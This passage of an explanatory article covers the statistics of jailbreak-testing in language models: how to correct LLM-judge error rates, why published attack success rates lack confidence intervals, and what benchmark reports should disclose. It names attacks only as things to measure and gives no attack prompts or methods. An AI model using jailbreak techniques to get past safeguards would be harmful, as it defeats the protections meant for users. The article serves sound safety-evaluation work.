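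The judge must therefore have made fewer false alarms on the benchmark's answers than on the human-labelled ones. The 859 labelled answers came from only 15 requests, and from 12 models instead of the benchmark's eight, so they may have included a larger share of hard cases. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They grade each model relative to a reference model, which corrects for errors that the judge makes equally on all models but not for errors that vary between models. Three of the eight models had lower unsafe rates under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues list several possible explanations, including that the judge could not decode some of the answers.

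A safer approach is to have people check a random sample of the test's own answers. Arawjo uses a method called prediction-powered inference, which in its basic form is

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the checked answers.

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 1,000 answers, and people check 100 of them at random. The judge flagged 12 of these 100, but only three of the 12 are harmful, and it missed one other harmful answer. The average difference between the human and judge labels is −8 points, so the corrected rate is 4%. This method does not need t and f from another dataset, but it requires a random draw, or at least known selection probabilities. If people checked only the answers that looked suspicious, the average difference would not apply to the rest.

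In this example, the judge makes the estimate less precise. The corrected rate and the rate from the 100 human labels alone are both 4%, but the standard error is about 3 points for the corrected rate and 2 for the human labels. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Here it is 0.16. Refined versions of the method give a weak judge less weight.

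The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with humans. Arawjo found that for many agreement measures on numeric scores, uncorrected judge scores were most likely to produce a false positive when agreement was "almost perfect".

### How papers and benchmarks report failure rates

Most published jailbreak rates come without any statement of uncertainty. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 papers on language model safety and counted four (10%) that used statistical tests, or two (5%) after excluding tests unrelated to variation in the attack success rate. Even the lower count may be too high, because those two papers reported precision and recall, which describe a classifier's accuracy and are not statistical tests. Benchmark papers in general report statistics somewhat more often. Arawjo cites a review of more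 than 400, of which 16% reported any.

The missing intervals would often be wide. Beyer and colleagues found that some papers use only about 50 prompts. With 50 prompts and a 50% success rate, the margin of error is 14 percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the differences that papers use to rank attacks.

The MLCommons benchmark is a recent industry example, with co-authors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Maple and colleagues publish their judge's error rates, which few others do, and acknowledge that their requests are not a random sample of each type of harm. But their table of results by type of harm gives rates to a hundredth of a percentage point without intervals. For violent crimes without an attack, the unsafe rate is 1.56%, or 3 of the 192 answers that eight models gave to 24 requests. If the answers were independent, the Clopper–Pearson interval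 would be 0.3% to 4.5%.

The answers are not independent, because all eight models answered the same 24 requests. The three unsafe answers could all be responses to one request. In that case, the share of requests in a wider population of this kind that get an unsafe answer from at least one of the eight models could be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%. The published table does not show how many requests produced the three unsafe answers. Reviewers also picked the 24 requests from 75 candidates, favouring short and direct ones that were easy to combine with attacks, so neither interval is based on a random sample of requests.

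Maple and colleagues plan to use a larger human-labelled set and reduce the margins of error in the next version. They keep the attack prompts secret to prevent misuse, but they could still give readers enough data to calculate intervals. A table with an anonymous number for each request and the count of unsafe answers from each model would show how failures cluster.

### What a report should disclose

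Frequentists, likelihoodists and Bayesians will calculate different intervals from the same test, so no single interval will satisfy all of them. A report can include the information each group needs to calculate its own.

1. The prompt population and the success criterion. The criterion should cover borderline cases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), for example, counts answers that people labelled "partially successful" as jailbreaks, and a stricter rule would change both the measured rate and the judge's error rates.
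2. How the tester chose the prompts, with each one's selection probability if it is known, the size of the pool and of any groups within it, and any prompts that the tester discarded or replaced.
3. The results for each prompt, with the number of attempts and failures and the order in which they came. Totals alone hide whether 300 clean answers came from 30 prompts or 300.
4. The rule for ending the test, including any limit on attempts. Frequentists need it to calculate p-values and ordinary confidence intervals, unless the tester used a confidence sequence. Others need it to check that the decision to stop depended only on the log.
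5. The model version, the sampling settings and the seeds, and whether different prompts shared an attack seed.
6. The judge's version, instructions and temperature, and how many verdicts it gave on each answer. As Monteuuis and colleagues showed, the last two can change the measured rate by tens of points.
7. The judge's errors against human labels, as counts and not only percentages, so that readers can calculate the uncertainty of the correction. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a separate breakdown for each model and attack. The report should also say how the tester chose the answers for human checking.
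8. Every run of the test, including those that the headline figure leaves out, and the reason for choosing the one it uses.
9. For a Bayesian interval, the prior, and the result under at least one other reasonable prior.

For the test with three failures in 100, most of this fits in a file with 100 rows and a page of notes. The tester should save it when running the test, because a rate often can't be corrected afterwards without a detailed log. Chouldechova and colleagues found this when they tried to reanalyse published comparisons.
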